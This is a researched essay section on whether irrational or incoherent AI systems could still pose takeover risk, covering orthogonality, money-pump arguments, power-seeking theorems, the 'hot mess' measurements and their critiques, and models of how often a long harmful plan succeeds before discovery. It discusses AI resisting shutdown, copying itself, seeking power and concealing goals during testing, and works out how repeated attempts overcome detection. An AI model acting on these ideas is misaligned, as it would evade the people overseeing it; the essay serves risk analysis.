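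An article on the blog of Oxford University Press (2015) traces the debate over whether goals can be irrational to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. In Hume's tradition, it is irrational to keep a belief that doesn't fit the world, but desires can't be criticised in this way. A mismatch between a desire and the world is a reason to change the world. Philosophers in Kant's tradition think that reason can judge ends as well as means. Very absurd goals might disappear as machines became more intelligent, but only if these philosophers are right and a sufficiently intelligent machine would also act on its judgement. A machine could correctly judge its own goals to be absurd and still pursue them, much as people smoke even when they think they shouldn't.

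Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses two notions of intelligence. Its defenders mean general intelligence when they predict that machines will outclass humans. This is the kind people have, and it includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. But they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has, when they claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal. A machine with general intelligence might question an absurd goal, and nobody has shown that a machine with only instrumental intelligence, which would not question it, would surpass humans across the board.

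This demand for consistency is fair, and a defender of orthogonality has to choose one notion. The instrumental notion seems enough here. A machine that never questions its goal may be poor at problems that need to be reframed, but it could still be expert at breaking into computers or planning a military campaign, two of the skills Carlsmith singles out. Bostrom's thesis only concerns what is possible. It shows that an absurd goal doesn't by itself make a machine weak, but leaves open how often training would produce a strong machine with such a goal.

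### A money pump

The standard argument that incoherent preferences must harm an agent is called the money pump. It works like the night assistant's cycle of cancelled orders, except that somebody else sets up the cycle and collects the fees.

Suppose a buying agent owns a crate of apples and has $100. It prefers pears to apples, quinces to pears, and apples to quinces, and it will pay $1 to swap a crate of one fruit for a crate of another it prefers. A trader offers it pears for its apples and a dollar, then quinces for its pears and a dollar, then apples for its quinces and a dollar. The agent sees each trade as an improvement and accepts all three, which leaves it with the apples it started with and $97. After 33 rounds it has its apples and $1, and after one more swap it has a crate of pears and no money.

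John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that the preferences are not circular, and another is that the agent can rank any two options or call them equal. Economists and philosophers have devised sure-loss arguments for the other conditions too.

Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that a system able to improve itself would remove preferences that waste its resources. Other writers argued that training or competition would eliminate systems with such preferences. On both accounts, advanced AI would end up maximising expected utility. It would also try to gain money and computing power and to keep existing, because these help with almost any goal. In a passage of his paper that Loosemore quotes, Omohundro predicts that without special precautions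 such a system will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety.

### Why the prediction does not follow

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that the theorem has no content when people apply it to AI in this way. The buying agent looks foolish if we assume it cares about fruit and money. But the theorem allows outcomes to be whole histories, so the agent could care about those instead. If its utility function gives 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those 100 swaps and 0 to every other history, then it performed perfectly. One can describe any behaviour as maximising some function of this kind, including the behaviour of a machine that never seeks power, so the theorem alone doesn't predict power-seeking. That prediction requires an extra assumption about what the agent cares about.

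In the comments under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Shah writes that advanced AI will probably have goals. He reasons that people will use AI to achieve things, and that the only way they know to make a very capable system do what they want is to build one that pursues goals.

Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument from sure losses, and refers readers to the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley's objection concerns agents that cannot rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent has a crate of apples and a dollar, which it prefers to the apples alone, but it has no preference between pears and either of these. This differs from valuing them equally, because if pears were worth exactly as much as apples, the agent would prefer apples and a dollar to pears. Such an agent might swap the apples and the dollar for pears, then swap the pears for the apples alone,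 and end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this loss by never accepting anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. It would then take the pears but refuse the last trade. The agent still doesn't maximise expected utility, because the value of pears would have to equal both the value of apples alone and the higher value of apples with a dollar.

The same rule protects the buying agent with circular preferences. It pays $1 to trade its apples for pears, then refuses to trade the pears for quinces because it likes quinces less than the apples it gave away. It has spent $1 and has pears, which it prefers to apples.

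Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, likewise concludes that the risk of exploitation does not show that AI systems will maximise expected utility. One practical reason to agree is that a money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, controls what is on offer, and can keep the trades coming. An agent that rarely meets such a trader loses little by remaining exploitable, and changing its preferences may be worse for it than the occasional loss. Grace makes the related point, in the essay that opened the first section, that if sure losses push AI systems towards consistency, someone would have to find out how strong the push is and how fast it acts on a given system.

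All this weakens one argument that advanced AI will seek power, but it doesn't support premise 2 and may even count against it. If money pumps were common and ruinous, incoherent agents would be weak, as premise 2 requires, but training or competition would probably replace them with coherent ones. If money pumps are rare and easy to avoid, a system can remain incoherent and still be capable.

### Whether capability brings rationality

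David Krueger illustrates the convergent rationality thesis from the first section with a program that learns to classify examples and is scored on accuracy. Some examples are ambiguous, so even the best program will make mistakes. A program that pursued only its score would, given the chance, tamper with the test until only easy examples remained. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they could. The strong form of the thesis implies that a program with enough capacity would start tampering under enough pressure from training.

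Krueger suspects the strong form is wrong. An imperfectly rational agent may try to improve itself, but he thinks there may be levels of rationality it cannot reach on its own, just as adding one repeatedly never reaches infinity. Developers can also make an agent short-sighted or build in a flawed picture of its surroundings. If such flaws last, they might serve as safety measures, since a very capable system that thinks only about the next minute is unlikely to plan a takeover.

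Inconsistent preferences may not last. One comment under the post quotes OpenAI researchers who had trained simulated robots using a network with no memory. The researchers believed that in some cases a robot stored information in the position of its arms. If so, training had found a way around a limit the designers had built in, and the robot needed no insight into its own design. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that a capable system that never became rational itself could still help somebody build one that was. The next section covers measurements of how consistent today's models are and whether larger ones do better.

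Krueger does not think it would be very reassuring if his thesis were wrong. He describes AI systems that resemble superintelligent humans. They have plenty of cognitive biases but are purposeful enough to outcompete people, and they are unsure whether less intelligent beings matter morally.

In the comments, Krueger and Shah disagreed about what counts as irrational. Krueger proposed a system that plans up to a million years ahead and ignores everything later. He thought it might be irrational in one sense, because its preferences change over time, and still be extremely competent at pursuing its goals. Shah saw nothing irrational about it. Krueger then asked about a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, and Shah replied that this agent was also rational and that its preferences just seemed strange to him.

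Shah and Krueger had been imagining different agents. Shah meant an agent with a fixed deadline, which cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, cares about the remaining three. Krueger meant an agent whose window moves with it, so that after two seconds it again cares about the next five. Shah agreed that an agent with a moving window is inconsistent, and that it seems less rational and less competent at pursuing goals.

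Preferences that are inconsistent over time can make an AI system much less competent. A hypothetical AI forester manages trees that gain value every day. It cares equally about the current day and the next 29, and not at all about any later day. On 1 June, its best plan is to fell the trees on 30 June, but on 2 June, its best plan is to fell them on 1 July. It postpones the felling by a day every day and never sells any timber. A forester with a fixed deadline of 30 June would fell the trees on that date.

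The moving window keeps the agent from ever achieving its goal, but the agent still ends up with a very large forest. If the same agent gathered money or computing power, it might keep acquiring more and never reach the day it planned to use them. Its inconsistency would not help people who needed those resources. With Krueger's window of a million years, the agent could carry out any plan that produced results within a few centuries.

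Humans are the only general planners anyone has studied at length, and their preferences are inconsistent. They plan to save and then spend, and their choices shift with the wording of a question. They compensate with written plans, contracts, deadlines and reminders from colleagues. An organisation can pursue an aim for decades even though every member wavers. An AI agent can use some of the same supports, since the software around it can keep a plan in a file and show it to the model again at each step. Inconsistent preferences would then stop the project only if they disrupted the written plan or the agent's willingness to follow it.

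### How much power-seeking remains

Power is useful for so many purposes that one might expect even an inconsistent agent to want it. Tarsney works out how far this holds for an ideal agent, which provides a baseline for agents that are not ideal. He equates an agent's power with the range of results it can bring about, where a result may be a probability distribution over outcomes. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he gives it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. He proves that if one situation offers every result another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first.

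For example, suppose the agent must choose between a position that lets it bring about outcome 1 or 2 and a more powerful one that lets it bring about 1, 2 or 3, and that it values no two outcomes equally. There is a one in three chance that it likes outcome 3 best, in which case it chooses the more powerful position. Otherwise, its favourite outcome is available from both positions, and it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the more powerful position with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

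Survival fits this pattern, with a little idealisation. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it no longer existed by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney shows that an agent will choose extra power with probability 1 if, whatever its goal, that power lets it improve on every result the weaker position offers.

In many choices, the kind of influence an agent would prefer depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. The first lets it eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one will choose the first, because it can then rule out the bad outcome, whereas the second would leave a one-in-six risk. An agent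 that cares only about getting one particular outcome will choose the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Tarsney concludes that the appeal of power is a good guide to behaviour mainly when an agent has a real prospect of near-total control, and may predict little in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and takes substantial resources.

All of this assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. Without it, his first result can fail. If the buying agent can choose between apples and pears, it takes the pears. If quinces are added, it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks, so the wider choice does not clearly benefit it. An agent that merely lacks some preferences is better off, because it can always find an option to which it prefers nothing else.

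Even the agent with circular preferences among fruits has a use for money. It runs out of cash after 100 swaps, and more cash would let it make the next swap it wants, whichever fruit it is holding. The usefulness of power to an agent with conflicting aims therefore depends on whether those aims need the same resources, and many aims need money, computing time and staying switched on.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power helps agents reach many different goals, that agents in fact pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, and he thinks the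 leading arguments do not.

Thorstad criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, which get the highest reward possible. Under most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, an optimal agent keeps its options open and so avoids being switched off, since shutdown leaves it with a single state for ever. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. By the same reasoning, most optimal agents would enter Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would recognise the trick and stay out, then counting states isn't a reliable way to predict what it would do. He adds that the number of possible reward assignments doesn't show how often training produces them.

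These are strong objections to a general expectation of power-seeking, but they are no reason to worry less about irrational agents in particular. Thorstad sets aside the question of whether AI agents will maximise expected utility, and his bank example depends on a person whose scruples outweigh the money every time the chance comes up. An agent with shifting preferences might have those scruples on most days but not on others, and one lapse would be enough if the agent could then seize something that nobody could take back.

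Grace's essay leaves open how strongly the various pressures on AI systems push them towards pursuing goals consistently, and how consistently a system would have to pursue them to cause a disaster. An ideal maximiser may have enough consistency, and a rock has none. Humans fall somewhere in between, and some have been consistent enough to take over countries.

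## Whether more capable systems are less erratic

How much premise 2 matters depends on whether AI systems become less irrational as they become more capable. If they do, the systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will be fairly rational, and ignoring the irrational ones will add little risk. If they don't, premise 2 applies to powerful future systems as well as weak present ones, and being wrong about it could be dangerous.

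### A survey of animals, people, organisations and machines

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed to human beings, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet change their aims and sabotage their own plans all the time. The usual fear of a superintelligent machine, as he describes it, assumes instead that the machine will be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

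To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed one kind of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them. He asked each rater to judge only one quality so that nobody would think about how the two were related.

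The results fitted his rule. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent one group thought an entity was, the less coherent the other group usually thought it was. The raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

The raters agreed well about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed wildly. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and warns that the raters may have understood the question in different ways. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A company that makes phones, funds a museum and lobbies for lower tariffs has no single goal, but its departments may never get in one another's way. It would get a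 lower mark from a rater who thought mainly about single goals than from one who thought about self-sabotage. Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that cleverer creatures may seem less coherent merely because they are harder to understand. Crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

He concluded that an AI system without any consistent goal is more likely in practice than one that narrowly pursues the wrong goal, and that its risks are "more in line with industrial accidents or misinformation" than with existential catastrophe. He added that this kind of misalignment is less likely to surprise people, because incoherence will be obvious at every stage of development. If so, that would support premise 3. Incoherence would plausibly be obvious in a model that blunders every day, but if a model blunders once in 10,000 runs, its developers may not notice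 the fault until somebody has put the model in charge of something important.

The survey gives little support to premise 2. It found that more intelligent animals tend to be less coherent, yet the most intelligent of them have driven many others to extinction. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the blog post, recommends asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein himself acknowledges that a more intelligent entity might be less coherent and still be better at getting what it wants, which the next section discusses.

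### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four other researchers used measurements instead of raters' opinions. For *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they ran language models many times on the same tasks and examined what kinds of mistakes the models made. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

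Their method comes from statistics. Suppose a freezer thermometer always reads four degrees too high. Its error is entirely bias, which is the gap between its average reading and the truth, and its squared bias is 16. Another thermometer reads four degrees too high half the time and four degrees too low the other half. It is right on average, so it has no bias, but its readings have a variance of 16. The average squared error is 16 in both cases. In general,

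error = bias² + variance

and Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a set:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value close to 1 means nearly all of its error comes from differences between runs. For multiple-choice questions, they mostly use a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Squared error gave similar results.

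A model can have a higher error-incoherence than another and still be less erratic in the ordinary sense, because error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. For example, if model A has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25 per cent. If model B has a squared bias of 0.002 and a variance of 0.018, its error is 0.020 and its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. B's total error is one twentieth of A's, and its variance is less than a fifth of A's, so B gives steadier results on repeated runs.

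Hägele and colleagues had agents repair software and checked the repairs with unit tests, small programs that each check whether the code does one thing correctly. Over many tests, an agent's error-incoherence is roughly the chance that it would pass a test it has just failed if it ran again. To see why, suppose an agent passes a given test in a share q of its runs. On their formula, its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which is q, so it is 0 for an agent that never passes the test and 90 per cent for one that passes in nine runs out of ten.

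So high error-incoherence is a sign that a system can do the task but does it unreliably, which is far from the general incompetence that premise 2 needs. The figure also doesn't measure how bad the failures are or whether they resemble one another. An agent that passes 90 per cent of its runs and deletes the customer database on the rest scores the same on that test as one that also passes 90 per cent but makes a different harmless mistake each time it fails.

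### What the measurements found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They were frontier models when the team ran the experiments in the summer of 2025, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

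The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (from the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (from MMLU). The agents also attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, with limits of an hour and 250 messages per task. Other questions covered safety, such as whether the models would accept being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers or runs for every item. For the science and general-knowledge questions, it used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each. In one case, which the team picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected on almost every run.

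Their clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more before answering, and on programming tasks where the agents took more actions. This held for every frontier model and every type of task they measured. For Qwen3 on the science questions, the increase was almost the same in models of all sizes, although the larger ones got more answers right.

Harder tasks could just as well have lowered the ratio, because a unit test that an agent never passes adds nothing to the variance. This suggests that the result is not trivial, although a commenter under one of the critiques below thought it was, because harder tasks take longer and produce more slips.

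Difficulty might still explain the pattern in some other way, and Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out. They split the 30 or so attempts at each question at the median length and compared the short attempts with the long ones. Accuracy was about equal in the two halves, but the long attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same pattern on the programming tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

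The correlation between longer attempts and more varied answers does not establish its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that the cause may lie in the questions rather than the models. Some questions may have one answer that anybody can defend in two lines and several others that only a long argument could support. Long attempts at such questions would produce more varied answers whoever wrote them. The post accepts the correlation and disputes only what it implies about the models. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work alone for a day, the correlation matters more than its cause, because it implies that failures on long jobs will be hard to predict from one run to the next.

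Longer reasoning probably does not in itself make models more erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning limit in the models' settings, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a higher limit gives a model more room to go back and correct itself. The high variance appeared when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question.

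The results on size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, using reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, although the researchers describe the rise as noisy. As models grew, squared bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank more slowly on the harder questions and so made up more of the remaining error. When the test was repeated with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, error-incoherence on the hardest general-knowledge questions tended to rise with size for Gemma but not for Llama.

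Hägele and colleagues explain in the blog post that accompanies the paper that bias and variance both drop as models grow, so total error falls. A larger model's results therefore usually vary less than a smaller model's on the same task. But growth has not reliably made the remaining failures on hard tasks more uniform. People also give stronger models longer and harder jobs, which tends to make their results more erratic.

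In another experiment the team trained its own small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that walks step by step to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. Each network trained on 20,000 such walks, then had to take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the right path for longer, and extra size reduced their bias much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps. This is the reverse of the worry that a system will become a skilled planner before it has the right goal.

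That inference needs care because the variance here comes from different starting points, not from repeated runs. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a second walk from the same point would have been identical. The smaller networks also lost the path after a while and got stuck, which held their variance down. On this ratio, a network that has stopped moving therefore looks more coherent than one that is still moving toward the bottom.

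Finally, the team tested how much it helps to combine attempts by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each of the science questions and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. Averaging ten runs of Model A would reduce its variance from 0.10 to 0.01, but its total error only from 0.40 to 0.31. Averaging ten runs of Model B would reduce its total error from 0.020 to 0.0038, less than a fifth of the original. Errors are therefore easiest to remove in a system with high error-incoherence, provided someone can pay for the extra runs.

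Averaging several attempts works for answers to questions, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually cannot undo one attempt before making the next. If one of the night assistants in the first section throws out the contents of a freezer, those contents are lost whatever happens on the other nineteen nights.

### What Hägele and colleagues conclude

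Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. Their research gives the most support to the idea that advanced AI will be irrational, yet they still expect serious harm from it. At most, the research supports the narrower claim that irrational systems can be ignored as a source of takeover risk.

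Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to their results, which is that bias can have two sources. A model may depart from the objective that its developers trained it on, or the objective may depart from what the developers wanted. They believe the objective in their own tasks was sound, because the developers wanted correct answers and the tasks measured correctness. Where developers choose a poor objective, they worry that this fault will come to dominate, because greater capability removes the other sources of error but not this one. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that managed an electricity grid and was scored on the number of outages. Hägele and colleagues would therefore expect such an agent's failures to become more systematic as it improved.

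They also did not investigate why errors become less consistent as the reasoning gets longer, though they offer two considerations. The first is that small deviations tend to pile up over a series of steps unless something corrects them. The second is that a language model is, mathematically, a system that moves from state to state, and very few such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. They could not apply their formula to open-ended goals either, because bias can only be measured against a right answer. For safety questions without answer options, they could only measure how much the answers varied in meaning.

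### The dispute over the paper

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong on 4 February, criticises the paper for defining "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense and then drawing conclusions that depend on the everyday one. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. He asks why this should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

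RobertM also disputes the claim about model size. He argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3 on general knowledge, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest, and he thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise. The small networks in the valley were the clearest exception, but he gives them almost no weight because their bias came from a lack of ability, whereas the bias that worries people about superintelligence comes from a system that can do what its designers want but does something else.

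He also objects that a system concealing a bad goal during testing would make few mistakes then, and those may well be random. Defenders of the paper can answer that such a system would count as biased once it acted on the goal, because it would repeatedly reach the same unwanted result. That is correct, but the tests would reveal this bias only if they included an occasion on which the system chose to act. The experiments measure how models fail at tasks they are attempting, so they would not detect a concealed goal.

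RobertM answers the theoretical argument with a short, convincing rebuttal that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 generated. Hardly any possible systems pursue a fixed goal, but hardly any produce grammatical English either, and language models do so routinely because training is a directed search for unusual systems. RobertM adds that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Another commenter thought the paper's whole premise ridiculous because the industry is competing so eagerly to complete ever longer tasks. However, a model can succeed at longer tasks every year while its remaining failures stay as varied as before.

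One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post and agreed with some of it. The author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team measured. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and named two properties that the team did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are consistent with one another.

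The second of these matters a great deal for premise 2. Suppose that on one night in twenty the laboratory's assistant concludes that the university wants all its samples destroyed, and works skilfully until morning to destroy them. On another night it decides that the building must be evacuated. Its errors differ from run to run, so its error-incoherence is high. But on each bad night it competently pursues a wrong aim, so it could carry out a harm that takes eight hours.

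David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thinks such a system would be unstable. He argues that if it keeps so little information about its objective that it can settle on a different one each time, it is also liable to lose its objective halfway through a task and act erratically. He sees this as a reason to take the measurements seriously. A capable system with one wrong goal should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin, so varied failures are some evidence that a system is not of that kind. His argument is reasonable for projects that last weeks. It is weaker for a single night's work, and weaker still if the software around the agent stores its plan in a file, as many agents' software does. Johnston himself calls the evidence extremely weak on whether much more capable AI will be prone to confusion or to scheming.

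Hägele and colleagues have since revised the paper, mostly changing its vocabulary. They replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the abstract's definition and in its claim that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate it. They kept the forecast of industrial accidents and the sentence RobertM objected to, about larger models being more incoherent in several settings.

The blog post changed more. The results were "evidence" about future failures in the version RobertM quoted and are now "a piece of evidence". Hägele and colleagues replaced the heading that greater scale does not imply supercoherence with one that refers only to whether errors become more coherent. They also marked the finding about long tasks as their most robust and added a paragraph on the limits of their method. They removed a paragraph warning that incoherent AI is not safe and that industrial accidents can do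 serious harm. RobertM had dismissed this warning as filler, but none of the criticism had shown it to be false. It was the passage most relevant to whether people can ignore irrational systems.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

None of these experiments tests for preference incoherence, the fault of the buying agent that kept swapping one fruit for another. A model's answers can vary and still favor the same option on average. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of consistency by having language models choose repeatedly between pairs of described outcomes, then checking how well a single utility function could account for the choices. They report that larger and more capable models have more consistent preferences.

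This appears to contradict the hot mess theory, since Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged how well a single utility function explains each entity's behaviour. But it is compatible with the measurements of error, because a model can have consistent preferences on average and still be erratic from one run to the next. Suppose a model picks pears over apples in 60 per cent of runs, quinces over pears in 60 per cent, and quinces over apples in 70 per cent. On average it ranks quinces first and apples last, and a utility function with some random noise added would fit its choices almost perfectly. Yet if someone asks each of the three questions once, in separate runs, the answers will form a circle about 22 per cent of the time.

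The method forces the model to choose, so it can produce a preference between two things that the model would otherwise treat alike. A model may also favour whichever option comes first. If researchers correct for this by averaging over both orders, a model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent between the outcomes, and a utility function will fit that apparent indifference easily. The main weakness is that the choices are answers to a questionnaire, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do, like GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours.

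If the result nevertheless holds for what agents do, the four kinds of irrationality will not fade together. Preferences may become more stable as models grow, while performance on long tasks stays uneven. Uneven performance would then be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an agent with stable preferences would favor the same outcomes on every attempt, even if many attempts failed. Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that researchers should watch for intelligence and coherence starting to rise together, as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely. Mazeika and colleagues report that the two already rise together, at least in models' stated preferences.

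## How much error a dangerous plan can survive

Sohl-Dickstein qualified his hot mess theory in 2023, writing that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. A system can therefore become more effective even as that fraction falls. For example, a new model with three times the raw capability of an old one but half the coherent fraction is one and a half times as effective.

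This is only a rule of thumb, because neither quantity has a unit. It also counts incoherent effort only as waste, but one blunder in a long plan can undo earlier steps or alert somebody. How much errors set back a plan therefore depends on the plan's length, how many attempts the system gets, what happens after a failure, and whether the system can correct itself along the way.

### A half-life for plans

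METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of computing tasks and tested AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

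The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of ruining a task in every minute of human work the task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with a half-life equal to its 50 per cent horizon h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

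2^(−t/h)

For example, an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon attempts a harmful plan that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The plan is ten half-lives long, so the agent succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, or about 0.1 per cent of the time. At that rate, premise 2 seems to hold even for a fairly competent agent.

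But software can make many attempts. If a thousand copies each try once, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62 per cent.

Failures usually leave traces, however. Suppose that the attempts come one after another, and that each failure carries a 10 per cent chance that somebody discovers the scheme and shuts it down for good. The agent then gets about ten attempts on average, and its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failure ends the scheme, the chance of eventual success is

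p / (p + d(1 − p))

Most of the protection in this example comes from the people watching, because with the agent's unreliability alone, the chance of disaster would still be 62 per cent.

The formula also gives a rough answer to the question of where error stops limiting harm. Eventual success becomes more likely than not at about the point where p equals d, when an attempt is as likely to succeed as a failure is to bring discovery. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is a small threat to a bank that detects one failure in ten. It would probably get in eventually if the bank detected only one in ten thousand. (How often people do notice what agents are doing is a matter for "Capable agents with poor judgement: the incidents of 2026".)

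A longer horizon can also quickly remove the protection. The figures below are for the same 160-hour plan, with a 10 per cent chance of shutdown after each failure.

| 50 per cent horizon | Success in one attempt | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | 1% |
| 32 hours | 3% | 24% |
| 64 hours | 18% | 68% |
| 128 hours | 42% | 88% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated from METR's data since late 2024 that horizons at 80 per cent reliability were doubling every 4.2 months. METR finds very similar trends at 50 per cent reliability. If the pace held, horizons would grow from 16 to 64 hours in eight to nine months.

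### The shape of the curve

Ord offered the constant risk as a rough regularity and a default assumption, and in February 2026 he gave it up. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that lets the risk per hour rise or fall as a task proceeds. Hamilton found that it falls. For AI agents, the chance of success is closer to

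2^(−(t/h)^0.6)

The agent with the 16-hour horizon then completes the 160-hour plan 6 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown after each failure, its chance of ever succeeding is 40 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Hamilton's exponent for people is lower still, about 0.37, which means they succeed about 20 per cent of the time on tasks ten times as long as their horizon. Ord had suggested earlier that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes.

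The revised curve implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks. If the risk were constant, an agent with a 16-hour horizon could do 14-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability. On Hamilton's curve, it could reach that reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute.

METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's. At a slope close to that of some recent models, it gives the 160-hour plan about a 9 per cent chance of success, roughly ninety times the estimate from the constant-risk rule. All three curves fit the measured tasks fairly well, but they give very different estimates when extrapolated to tasks much longer than the horizon. Anyone who argues that a long plan is beyond an agent's reach has to extrapolate in this way.

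Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show how risk changes within a task, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all plans suit an agent. Its half-life is 160 hours on those plans and 4 hours on the rest, and the risk per hour stays constant within each plan. The agent completes about 50 per cent of 16-hour plans, so its measured horizon is 16 hours. It completes half of the suitable 160-hour plans and almost none of the unsuitable ones, or 25 per cent overall. The risk per hour seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes on long plans come from suitable ones.

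The estimate of 0.1 per cent therefore assumes that an hour of work is equally hard for the agent in every plan. Harmful plans that suit the agent may be far more likely to succeed, and a horizon averaged over many software tasks can't be used to identify them.

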